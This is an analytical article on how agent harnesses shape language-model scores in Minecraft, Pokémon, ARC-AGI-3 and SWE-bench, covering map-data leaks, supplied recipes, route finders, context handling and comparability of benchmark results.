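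A log makes four planks, and two planks make four sticks, so the whole chain takes 3 logs, 11 cobblestones, 3 pieces of iron ore and some furnace fuel. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that experienced players need 20 minutes on average, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

### Pixels or a programming interface

An agent that plays from pixels receives the screen image and sends key presses and mouse movements, up to 20 times a second. To mine diamond ore, it has to recognise the ore in the image, reach it without falling into lava, aim at it and hold down the mouse button until the ore breaks.

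An agent can skip all of this by using Mineflayer, an open-source programming library for controlling a Minecraft character. Harnesses built on it often include a function such as `mineBlock`. When the model calls this function with "diamond_ore", the code searches the game's data for a block of that name, then has the character walk to it, mine it and pick up the diamond. The model doesn't have to recognize the ore, find it or work out a route to it.

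### How Voyager works

The best-known agent of this second kind is Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which uses OpenAI's GPT-4. It aims to discover as many different things as possible, and it works in a loop. GPT-4 first proposes a task suited to the agent's current situation, such as crafting a stone shovel. It then writes a program for the task, and the harness runs the program and returns any errors. A separate call to GPT-4 checks whether the task succeeded and, if not, suggests a correction. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task. The harness saves successful programs in a skill library and adds the five most relevant ones to the prompt when GPT-4 writes a new program.

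The model plays from a text description of the game, which gives the character's position, health and possessions, the time of day, and the names of blocks and creatures within 32 blocks. Its programs can call ready-made functions for exploring, mining, crafting, smelting, fighting and using chests. These functions also report why an action failed, for instance that a stick needs two more planks, so the model can learn a recipe by trying to craft something without the ingredients. The character keeps its possessions when it dies, so it loses much less by playing recklessly.

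Voyager collected 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the best of three general-purpose agent designs that Wang and colleagues adapted to Minecraft. It made a diamond tool in one of three runs. The researchers then removed or replaced parts of Voyager.

| Change | Effect on the number of items | What the difference credits |
|---|---|---|
| Random tasks | −93% | GPT-4's choice of the next task |
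| No self-check | −73% | A second GPT-4 call and the rule for moving on |
| No skill library | Progress levels off later in the run | Reuse of programs that GPT-4 wrote |
| GPT-3.5 writes the programs | About −82% (GPT-4 finds 5.7 times as many) | The model's programming |

Most of this credit goes to the model, because GPT-4 proposes the tasks, writes the skills and checks the results. But the random tasks were a very weak baseline. They came from a list of 101 items that Voyager had collected, so the agent might have to make an iron pickaxe before it had any wood. The 93% drop shows that a sensible order matters, but a simple rule that picks something the agent has the ingredients for might have prevented much of it. Wang and colleagues also tried a fixed list written by hand, which did worse than GPT-4's choices too, but that list was ten steps towards a diamond, and the score counted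 items of every kind.

The self-check result is also hard to interpret because, without the check, the agent spent four rounds on every task even if its first program worked. Some of the 73% drop may therefore come from wasted rounds. The skill library seems to matter mainly for speed. On four new tasks in a fresh world, Voyager succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts with the library and 11 of 12 without it, but needed fewer rounds with the library.

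None of these experiments removed `mineBlock` or the text description. Every version of Voyager they compared could find and mine a block with one command, so they can't show how much of the result depends on that command. Wang and colleagues left agents that play from pixels out of their comparison, explaining that they weren't trying to solve perception or motor control.

### Seeing through solid rock

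Mineflayer's block search also reveals blocks that a player couldn't see, because it searches all the map data that the game server has sent to the character's program. Voyager's prompt tells the model to keep the search distance at 32 blocks and adds "Do not cheat". But a sphere with that radius contains about 137,000 blocks, and the search will find a diamond buried anywhere inside it. A human player would have to dig tunnels and might not find one.

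*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to give the harness information about blocks that the character has not observed. It compared two conditions with the same models, functions and worlds. In the strict condition, the harness could use information only about blocks that the character had seen or touched. In the open condition, it could use information about every block in the loaded map around the character, as Mineflayer does. Each of six models played 50 one-hour games in each condition.

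Three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 32% to 40% of games in the strict condition and 76% to 94% in the open one. The strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached one in 72% of its games in the strict condition. On a 300-point progress scale, Kimi led the mid-sized models by 15 to 18 points in the strict condition. Access to hidden blocks raised the mid-sized models' scores by 32 to 40 points, enough to put each of them ahead of Kimi's strict-condition score. A leaderboard that mixed the two kinds of harness could easily rank the models in the wrong order.

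Information about hidden blocks accounts for nearly all of the gap. When Yi and colleagues kept the strict condition's other limits but let the harness report blocks hidden behind rock, two of the mid-sized models recovered 93% and 96% of the gap. Limiting the open condition to 32 blocks, as Voyager's prompt does, preserved 98% of the gap in the one model they tested with that limit.

Removing hidden blocks from the prompt would not have solved the problem either. In another version, the model's observations and its questions about the world followed the strict rule, and only the code inside the functions could use the whole map. That access alone recovered 70% of the gap for one model and 98% for the other, so an evaluator who read only the prompts would have missed most of the help. For example, in 737 of 851 calls by DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, the function for digging tunnels returned the location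 of a target before the character had broken a single block.

The leak matters much less when a task doesn't involve finding hidden things. Yi and colleagues also ran individual stages of the game, giving DeepSeek the tools it needed for each one. In stages where nothing was hidden, such as gathering wood or crafting, it succeeded in 148 of 150 strict attempts and 149 of 150 open ones. In stages that required finding hidden things, such as iron or diamonds, it succeeded in 41 of 150 strict attempts and 125 of 150 open ones. The strict diamond stage was difficult but possible. People using the same functions and information completed it in 22 of 30 attempts, compared with 11 for DeepSeek.

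Even the strict condition helps the model a lot. The character sees in every direction, even in complete darkness, and the harness names every visible block correctly. Narrowing its sight to roughly what appears on a screen cut DeepSeek's diamond rate from 32% to 10%. The skill library also gives ore depths and explains how to dig for diamonds, so the models didn't have to know this. Voyager depends on the open map data, so the experiment couldn't run it, and the effect on its own results is unknown. But Voyager's one diamond tool in three runs is very weak evidence that GPT-4 could find diamonds.

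### Recipes and scripted actions in Ghost in the Minecraft

*Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), released the same month as Voyager, avoided this leak but supplied much more of the plan. It gave GPT-3.5 crafting recipes and text from a Minecraft wiki. When the goal is a diamond, the model reads the relevant text and fills in a form with the materials and tools required. The harness then repeats the process for each material and tool until nothing is missing, and puts the resulting sub-goals in order.

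For each sub-goal, the model chooses from a short list of actions, such as explore, approach, mine and craft. Hand-written scripts carry out these actions using a standard route-finding algorithm. The scripts choose their targets with simulated laser beams that stop at the first solid block, and Zhu and colleagues write that "X-ray cheating is carefully avoided". However, the route finder uses a grid of all blocks within 10 units of the character, which may still reveal hidden caves or lava.

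A harness can also take over the search without revealing hidden blocks. When the model chooses to explore underground, the harness's script digs a systematic network of tunnels until the target comes into view. The model only has to decide when to look for diamonds, and the wiki text includes the right depth.

Zhu and colleagues added the parts one at a time and ran 40 ten-minute games with each version.

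| Help, added in order | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted actions only | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Goal split into sub-goals | 67.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Feedback after each action | 77.5% | 20% | 5% |
| Recipes and wiki text | 100% | 57.5% | 35% |
| Memory of earlier successful plans | 100% | 95% | 67.5% |

The fourth row is a fairly direct test of withholding recipes while keeping the model the same. GPT-3.5 made an iron pickaxe in 23 of 40 games when it had the recipes and wiki text, but in only 8 of 40 when it had to rely on its own knowledge of the game. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

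The wiki text may also have helped the agent find a diamond once it had an iron pickaxe. Before the text was added, 2 of the 8 games that produced an iron pickaxe ended with a diamond, compared with 14 of 23 afterwards. The text gives the depth at which diamonds occur, which could explain the increase, but eight games are too few to be sure. Adding the memory then raised the proportion only slightly, to 27 of 38, so its main contribution was to get the agent to an iron pickaxe more reliably.

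A harness-only baseline is missing. Ordinary code could expand the recipes into sub-goals and follow a fixed routine for each one. It would explore, approach and mine to get anything found in the ground, and craft everything else. If such a script also reached a diamond in about 67.5% of games, GPT-3.5 would have added almost nothing to the finished system. If the script often got stuck, the difference in success rates would measure the model's skill at recovering from failures, which is probably its most useful contribution.

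### Agents that learn from the screen

Zhu and colleagues compared their 67.5% success rate with 20% for VPT (Video PreTraining), a 2022 OpenAI agent that learned to use the keyboard and mouse largely by imitating online videos. They took this as evidence that language models overcome the limits of agents trained by trial and error. But VPT had to see, aim and craft for itself, while Ghost in the Minecraft had scripts for all of these and used a setting that makes blocks break much faster. The comparison shows that the whole system is better at getting diamonds, but not that GPT-3.5 is a better player than VPT. Zhu and colleagues also point out that their system needs no graphics processors for training, but this leaves out the computing used to train GPT-3.5.

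Agents that learn from pixels often get help from the interface too. DreamerV3, introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), was the first agent to collect diamonds by trial and error without human examples. Besides the picture, it received its inventory as data, and it could craft an item with a single action instead of clicking through the game's menus.

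Its successor, Dreamer 4, does use the menus. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and practised inside its own simulation of the game, without interacting with the real one. But during the test, the harness gives it a fixed list of 25 sub-tasks, including quantities, that starts with "mine log" and ends with "mine diamond".

| System | Perception | Movement | Recipes | Order of steps |
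|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | Learned, from pixels | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| DreamerV3 | Learned, from pixels and inventory data | Learned | Learned, with one-step crafting | Learned |
| Dreamer 4 | Learned, from pixels | Learned | Crafting learned, with quantities supplied | Supplied by the harness |
| Ghost in the Minecraft | Done by the harness, visible targets only | Done by scripts | Supplied by the harness | Worked out by GPT-3.5 and code |
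| Voyager | Done by the harness, including hidden blocks | Done by ready-made functions | GPT-4's memory and error messages | Chosen by GPT-4 |

The list made a large difference. Without the simulated practice, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in 38.4% of 1,000 games when it had no task prompts and 89.4% when it had them. For the iron pickaxe, the rates were 0.1% and 16.9%. The version without prompts had also trained without task labels, so the list may not account for the whole difference.

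Yet even with the complete plan from the list and the simulated practice, the full Dreamer 4 agent reached an iron pickaxe in 29% of games and a diamond in only 0.7%. It got a diamond in about 2% of the games in which it had an iron pickaxe, compared with 71% for Ghost in the Minecraft. The comparison is rough because time limits and digging speeds differed, but it suggests that much of the difficulty for an agent playing from pixels is finding and reaching the ore.

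### Language-model benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Most recent benchmarks compare models through a single interface. *Orak* (2025) uses Mineflayer and has eight target items, from a crafting table to a portal, with every run starting at the same place in the same world. *MineNPC-Task* (2026) also uses Mineflayer but has a rule against hidden shortcuts, and GPT-4o failed about 33% of its 216 subtasks. According to Yi and colleagues, that rule still allows access to any block in the loaded map, so a search can find blocks hidden behind rock.

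*GameWorld* (2026) has models play a Minecraft-style game with a keyboard and mouse. The models must handle perception and movement themselves, but they only have to collect nearby blocks, which takes very little planning. Good scores on *GameWorld* and *Orak* are evidence of almost entirely different abilities.

In *MC-EvoBench*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two systems, JARVIS-1 and Optimus-1, in which a language model plans and a separately trained controller handles the keyboard and mouse. They also ran each controller without the planner, which is close to a harness-only baseline.

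| Share of stages completed | Controller only | With a language-model planner |
|---|---|---|
| JARVIS-1 | 7.5% | 1.5% to 2.8% |
| Optimus-1 | 8.1% | 3.4% to 4.9% |
| Doing nothing | 1.5% | |

Adding a planner made both systems worse with each of the five language models Song and colleagues used. This is poor evidence about the models' planning, because the agents often failed while collecting wood or crafting the first items, so planning for later stages was rarely tested. One version of JARVIS-1 also matched the do-nothing agent on every measure, possibly because of a faulty connection between planner and controller. The result does show that a planner's score can depend heavily on whether the controller can carry out its instructions.

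In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) used a much lighter harness than Voyager's. They gave four copies of a Google model the standard Mineflayer library, its route finder and the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. They supplied no recipes, game advice or ready-made skills. The agents wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

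The agents' general instructions did tell them to verify results, build reusable tools and record lessons, much as Voyager's self-check and skill library do. But the agents had to decide what to check and save. In 2023, Voyager had a special component for each of these jobs, and this run suggests that a 2026 model can manage with a few sentences of instruction. This was one run on the Easy setting, so it can't show how reliably the model would succeed.

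The light harness still gave the agents hidden information. Faldor and colleagues note that the agents could detect blocks behind solid rock and read the dragon's internal state, and that playing from pixels remains much harder. But the agents did at least one important search themselves. They had to find an underground stronghold more than a kilometre away, far outside the loaded map. One agent threw two Eyes of Ender from different places. These objects fly towards the nearest stronghold, so the agent recorded both directions and calculated where the lines crossed. That point was 43 metres from the room it was looking for. Mineflayer supplied exact positions, but the agent chose the method and wrote the calculation.

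### Does a recipe list already contain the plan?

Wang and colleagues' defence of a high-level interface is reasonable. A researcher studying planning has no reason to make the model struggle with mouse control, and an agent that can't collect wood reveals little about how it would plan a long journey. *MC-EvoBench* shows how a weak controller can hide a planner's ability.

Critics can reply that the diamond task leaves the model little planning to do once the harness supplies the recipes. The table at the start of this section gives every tool in the chain, and a short program can work backwards from the iron pickaxe to three logs. *PilotRL* (2025) prints the prompt for TextCraft, a text-only crafting test. The prompt begins with a few useful recipes and allows each plan to use at most one of them, so the model mostly has to choose the right recipe and fetch its ingredients. If the harness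 also finds the ore, neither ordering the steps nor searching is a strong test of the model.

For the diamond task, this objection is largely right. Without the script-only baseline, Ghost in the Minecraft's 67.5% is weak evidence of planning by GPT-3.5. But withholding the recipes doesn't make the task a better test of planning, because the task then mainly tests whether the model has memorized them. Gemini 4 had learned a great deal about Minecraft in training, so a recipe list would probably have helped it much less than it helped GPT-3.5.

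Changing the recipes would help separate memory from planning. An evaluator could give the model a list of invented recipes, including dead ends and several routes to the same item, and compare the model with a program that searches the same list. *Agents that Matter* (2026) describes a crafting benchmark, PlanCraft, that does part of this by letting models look up recipes and including some targets that are impossible to make. For those targets, following the recipe isn't enough, and the model has to recognise that no available route will work.

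The defence is much stronger for longer tasks. The dragon kept recovering its health until one of the Gemini agents worked out that crystals on tall pillars were healing it. The agent also found that a player could reach the crystals without a pickaxe, by stacking dirt beside each pillar, and then break them by hand. Neither a recipe list nor the route finder could have supplied that plan. The model may have learned about the crystals from its training data, but it still had to identify the problem and find a solution with the materials available.

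## Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3: maps, route finders and adapted test setups

In the first Pokémon games, the player travels through towns, caves and buildings to catch and train creatures, win eight badges and defeat the Elite Four, a group of champions. The game waits while the player thinks, so even a slow language model can play it. A full game takes tens of thousands of actions, and models struggle both to find their way and to win battles. In Minecraft, a harness could take over route-finding with one function call. Pokémon harness developers added this kind of help piece by piece, often during a run.

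### What Gemini's harness added to the screen

Two public streams drew attention to the game in 2025. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, ran Claude Plays Pokémon, and Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, ran Gemini Plays Pokémon. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, both models were bad at reading the game's screens, but Gemini's harness did more to make up for this by supplying more detailed text labels and a map in text form.

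Zhang's harness also let Gemini call two helpers. The Decoder reports that both were other copies of Gemini.

| What the harness supplied | Kind of help | What remained for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Text labels for the squares on the screen | Raw state in readable form | Decide where to go |
| A map of the places visited so far | Derived facts, stored between visits | Choose what to explore next |
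| Pathfinder, which plans a route | Recommendation | Pick the destination and remember to ask |
| Boulder Puzzle Strategist | Recommendation | Recognise the puzzle and ask |
| A summary of earlier messages about every 100 actions | Memory | Use it |

*DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a commentary on Google's own report, explains that the pathfinder worked from a file that filled up as Gemini explored, so the map didn't reveal anything hidden. Zhang defends the map in his notes, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), arguing that people build mental maps as they play and language models can't yet do so independently. That is a good reason to supply a map if the aim is to see the rest of the game, but a poor one if the aim is to compare models with people, because keeping track of a cave is part of what makes it hard. The harness's map also retains every wall recorded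 on it, and its blank areas show the model where it hasn't been.

The pathfinder is harder to classify than the route finders in Minecraft, because a copy of Gemini worked out the route. The model therefore deserves credit for the search, although the harness supplied the map and set up a specialist to read it. The boulder helper contains more of the designer's knowledge, because someone who knew the game had already identified one type of puzzle that would stop the model and provided a helper for it.

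The harness left the decision to use the pathfinder entirely to Gemini. PC Gamer quotes an informal observation from Google's report that Gemini's reasoning seemed to get worse when its team was low on health, and that it would then go for long stretches without using the pathfinder. Google calls this "Agent Panic".

### Why the finishing times are not comparable

When the LessWrong post appeared, Gemini's run had reached about 68,000 actions and Claude's about 215,000. These counts depend on the interface, so they don't give a fair comparison of the models' efficiency. Crossing a room of 20 squares takes 20 decisions if the model presses one button at a time, but only one if it can name a destination and have the harness move the character there. Hours are no better, since they also depend on how fast the model's servers respond and how often it consults a helper.

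Zhang also changed the harness during Gemini's first run, so PC Gamer's figure of more than 800 hours to beat the Elite Four covers more than one version of it. The Decoder mentions that he corrected glitches and limited the use of items for escaping from caves. His notes say that he gave no walkthroughs and only one specific hint, that Gemini had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key, which he describes as a bug in the original game. He also points out that Claude's harness went through similar refinements before its stream began, so viewers couldn't see them.

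Gemini's second run was fully autonomous, according to the same notes. It had no help during the run, but Zhang had already refined the harness on the same game. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini Plays Pokémon was the first AI system to complete Pokémon Blue, a hard version of Yellow, and Crystal without losing a battle. The paper openly credits people's repeated refinement of the harness, so these results reflect the work of a developer who watched what went wrong, as well as the model and the harness.

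### One harness for several models, and runs from screenshots

In *Research Notes*, another LessWrong post, an anonymous researcher describes a fairer starting point, running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red with code based on Hershey's basic harness. The post's main lesson is that performance depends heavily on the harness and its tools. The researcher had expected this but still underestimated the effect.

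That harness later gained more features too. A follow-up, *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold*, lists a tool that walks to known coordinates, a running list of milestones, and a second model that explores systematically without being told the goal. It reports that all this "helps somewhat" but didn't make language models amazing at the game. A run with the later version would therefore not be comparable with the first ones, even though both versions started from the same code.

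By 2026, some models could finish a Pokémon game with much less help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed with what OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) calls a vision-only harness. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, says that Anthropic's Fable 5 beat the same game from screenshots. These runs are good evidence that neither model needed a text map or labelled squares to finish. They don't show how much those aids would have helped, because nobody has reported the same model playing FireRed with and without them. The models may also know the route from the many published walkthroughs.

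Another way to reduce the designer's share of the strategic work is to start with an almost empty harness and let the model build its own. In Karten and colleagues' Continual Harness, the model can store memories, write reusable skills, set up helper agents and rewrite its own prompt as it plays. Karten writes in a blog post that the system began Pokémon Red and Emerald with no memory, handmade tools or game-specific instructions and reached early to middle milestones, well short of the full games that Zhang's hand-refined harness completed. The model itself writes any route finder used in such a run, just as models wrote their own bots in Husky Hold'em.

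### Puzzles without instructions

Pokémon is a famous game, so it's hard to tell whether a model works out what to do or remembers it. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this by using games nobody has seen before. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 with 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, and describes it in the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the keys do, what the objects are and how to win. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial.

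A model's score depends on how few actions it needs. For each level it completes, the score is

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is a human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level on their first attempt. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Levels faster than the baseline earn a small bonus, unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels count for more. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions.

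A score of 100% is therefore harder to reach than it sounds. The foundation says humans can solve every game, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

The strategic work here is discovering the rules, and a harness that listed the objects or stated the goal would do a large part of it. The foundation therefore decided in March that its official leaderboard would use no harness. Every model got no tools and the same short prompt, which contained only the goal of winning and the reply format. Under these conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%.

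### What the adapted setup changed

But some software still has to pass the grids to the model and decide how much of the past to include. When OpenAI's staff looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, they found two problems with how the official software did this. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

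The 175,000-character limit leaves room for at most 42 grids, since each has 64 × 64 = 4,096 squares, and that assumes one character per square and nothing else in the conversation. The foundation's paper mentions a level that takes about 50 actions. Even a player as efficient as a person would lose the level's first grids from the conversation before finishing it.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and instead of dropping old messages it used compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth of the previous amount. OpenAI didn't report a run with only one of the changes, so their separate effects are unknown.

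ARC Prize, the foundation's public name, later adopted this arrangement as a second official test condition, the Provider Adapter. The original condition, in which a model carries forward whatever notes it writes, is now called the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two conditions on hidden games at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
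|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting hardly matters with the adapter, but with the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none. This is possibly because a model with private reasoning turned off reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, whereas at the low setting some of that reasoning becomes private and the harness discards it. ARC Prize's policy is to base each score on a single run, so the difference could also be partly luck.

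The last row also suggests that retained reasoning doesn't explain all of the improvement. If "none" means the model did no private reasoning, the adapter had nothing private to retain, yet it still raised the score by 61.5 points. Most of that gain would then have to come from how the adapter handles the visible history. Running the adapter with compaction switched off would help settle this.

### Remembering a conclusion and being given a fact

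Neither change gives the model any information about the puzzles. The adapter doesn't identify objects, mark walls, measure distances or suggest moves. If the model concludes that a blue square is a door, the adapter preserves that conclusion whether or not it is correct.

Zhang's map of the Pokémon world is also a kind of memory, but the harness records the squares itself, so a model that misreads a screen can correct itself from the map. A comparable aid in ARC-AGI-3 would be a list of objects and their positions, updated by code after every move. The code would then do some of the modelling that the benchmark is meant to test.

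Compaction comes closer to doing strategic work for the model, because writing a summary requires choosing what matters. The tested model deserves full credit for that choice only if it writes the summary itself. OpenAI's post says only that the company summarises long conversations and continues, and that its models are trained and deployed this way.

The adapter's results are therefore good evidence about what GPT-6 Astra can work out for itself. At its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. With the standard harness, its notes recorded objects, coordinates and planned moves in a compact notation it had made up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that the 99.9% in OpenAI's announcement depended on the setup, but the headline overstates the harness's role.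 GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two settings. Sol's figure is for the public games, which were different, but a gap of that size is hard to explain without a much better model.

ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox for running code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a route finder, then programs for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of model and tools, since its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. That is right for a comparison with people, but when models are compared with each other, the route finder counts in the model's favour because the model worked out the rules and wrote the program.

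### Which model is ahead?

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores under both conditions for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but only a standard-harness score for Claude Fable 5.2. The table also includes GPT-6 Astra's best scores.

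| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Earlier reports put Fable 5.2 at 79%, which is also the highest score in the standard column. But a chart of each model's best published score would rank Fable last, because it would compare Fable's result without an adapter to the other three models' results with one.

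The same mistake exaggerates progress over time. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9% as a sign that the model saturates the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on the hidden games was 7.8%, so the rise appears to be 92 points. With the standard harness for both models, the rise is 55 points, which is still very large.

The standard column isn't perfectly neutral either. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older programming interface that lacked features available for Claude. If so, the models didn't all have the same memory, even though they received the same prompt. A harness that discards private reasoning also puts models that do their best thinking there at the greatest disadvantage. The standard scores measure how well each model manages with notes alone, while the adapter scores are closer to how it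 would perform in its maker's own products. But three of the four models have nearly perfect adapter scores, so those scores can no longer be used to tell the three apart.

### Does a harness work on games its designers haven't seen?

The foundation also excluded harnesses because a designer can put the solution into one. It published an extreme example, a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves recorded from people. This harness-only baseline beats almost every model but would be useless on a new game. A transfer test can expose this problem. The designers build a harness using some games, then an evaluator runs the same model with and without it on games the designers haven't seen. If the harness helps only on the familiar games, it probably contributed knowledge of those games.

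The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers hadn't had access to. It calls the results extremely uneven and reports two, both for Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness from Duke University. The harness raised the score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of the game TR87, but in BP35 the score was 0% with and without it. The foundation calls this clear evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games.

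The printed example doesn't support that conclusion, because TR87 isn't one of the three games named as targets (LS20, FT09 and VC33). Unless the researchers had already seen TR87, the harness worked almost perfectly on one new game and failed on another, BP35, which may have been too hard for Opus 4.6 with any harness. The paper doesn't include average scores for the familiar and unfamiliar games with and without the harness, which would show how much of the benefit was lost on the unfamiliar ones.

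The Duke harness is also unlikely to work only on three games, because it lets the model write Python code to search its own record of past grids and actions, which is useful in almost any game of this kind. Later results support this. ARC Prize (2026) awarded the first milestone prize in its 2026 competition, which scores entries on hidden games, to a small open model in a similar harness. Tufa Labs, which made that entry, won the full competition in December with 72.56%, according to Faisal.

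*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, also with an open model. The system's agents test ideas about a game with short sequences of actions, and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. The system did not train on the test games. But Frieder designed it for ARC-AGI puzzles, and one of the selected entries switched to specially trained weights after six hours, so the score doesn't isolate what the harness added.

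High scores on the public games are much weaker evidence. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in play, and use it to plan. They reached 98.98% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. They also reran every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the higher score. If a model had an even chance of scoring 100 or 0 on each game, a single run would average 50, but this rule would raise the average to 75. Strands Agents reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its harness, against an official 30.16%. Outside teams can normally run only the public games, so the two scores probably come from different sets of games as well as different harnesses.

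The size of the gap between public and hidden scores is hard to interpret without knowing which set of games is harder. The March paper describes the hidden games as significantly more difficult, while ARC Prize's current policy describes the public ones as harder. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, which fits the March paper's description better. A cleaner transfer test would randomly split games of similar difficulty, show half to the harness designers and hide the rest.

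Passing such a test still wouldn't show that the model did the strategic work. StochasticGoose, which won a 2025 preview contest with 12.58% on three hidden games, used no language model. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture. Its search method was general enough to work on new games, and a harness containing that method would work on them for the same reason. To credit a language model with the result, an evaluator would also have to run the harness without the model.

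Success on new ARC-AGI-3 games also doesn't show that a harness would help elsewhere. The foundation counts a harness full of advice for this type of puzzle as overfitting, even if the particular game is new to it. Continual Harness is one of the few systems its developers have used on both Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3, but Karten describes finalising a version for ARC-AGI-3. A stricter test would freeze the harness after the Pokémon runs and use it unchanged on the puzzles.

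## Coding agents: the same model under different harnesses

Programming benchmarks allow more direct comparisons of harnesses than Pokémon or ARC-AGI-3, because researchers have often run one model on the same tasks in several harnesses. Some of these experiments found gaps between harnesses of more than 40 percentage points, and others found almost none. Very few of the harnesses told the model anything about the solution, so most of the large gaps need another explanation.

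### The decisions in one repair

The best-known test of this kind is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which contains 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each begins with an issue, a user's bug report or feature request that a developer later resolved. The model gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs the project's tests, at least one of which failed before the developer's fix and passed after it. The average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, and the developer's fix changes about 33 lines on average.

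Suppose a user reports that a charting library crashes when a chart has no data. A programmer has to find the responsible function, reproduce the crash with a short script, edit the code, and rerun the script and the existing tests. If several fixes seem to work, the programmer also has to choose one.

Harnesses differ in how many of these decisions they make for the model. Agentless, a 2024 system, runs the steps in a fixed order. At the other extreme, mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and little else.

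| Decision | Fixed pipeline (Agentless) | Minimal harness (mini-SWE-agent) |
|---|---|---|
| What to do next | Set by the harness | Left to the model |
| Finding the file | The model picks from a list of the project's files | The model searches with its own commands |
| Reproducing the fault | The harness always prompts for a test | The model decides whether to write one |
| Editing | The model writes several candidate patches | The model edits the code directly |
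| Testing | The harness tests every candidate | The model decides what to run |
| Choosing a fix | The harness applies a fixed rule | The model submits one patch |

Neither harness contains information about the particular bug. But the pipeline takes over some of the strategy, because it runs tests even when the model would have submitted its first idea untested. The pipeline can also hurt a capable model, because a strict sequence doesn't let the model go back if it picks the wrong file at the start.

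A person can also take over a step. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, points out that tools in which the user directs each step avoid the problem of finding the right code. A score obtained with such a tool partly measures the user's contribution.

### When the prompt contained the right files

The first SWE-bench experiments gave the model one prompt and one reply, with no tools. A whole project wouldn't fit in the prompt, so the harness chose files with BM25, a standard keyword search. For comparison, Jimenez and colleagues also ran an "oracle" setting, in which the harness looked up which files the developer had edited and put those in the prompt. Another version showed only the edited lines in those files and the 15 lines on either side.

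| What the harness put in the prompt | Tasks solved by Claude 2 |
|---|---|
| Files found by keyword search | 1.96% |
| Files the developer edited | 4.8% |
| Only the parts the developer edited | 5.9% |

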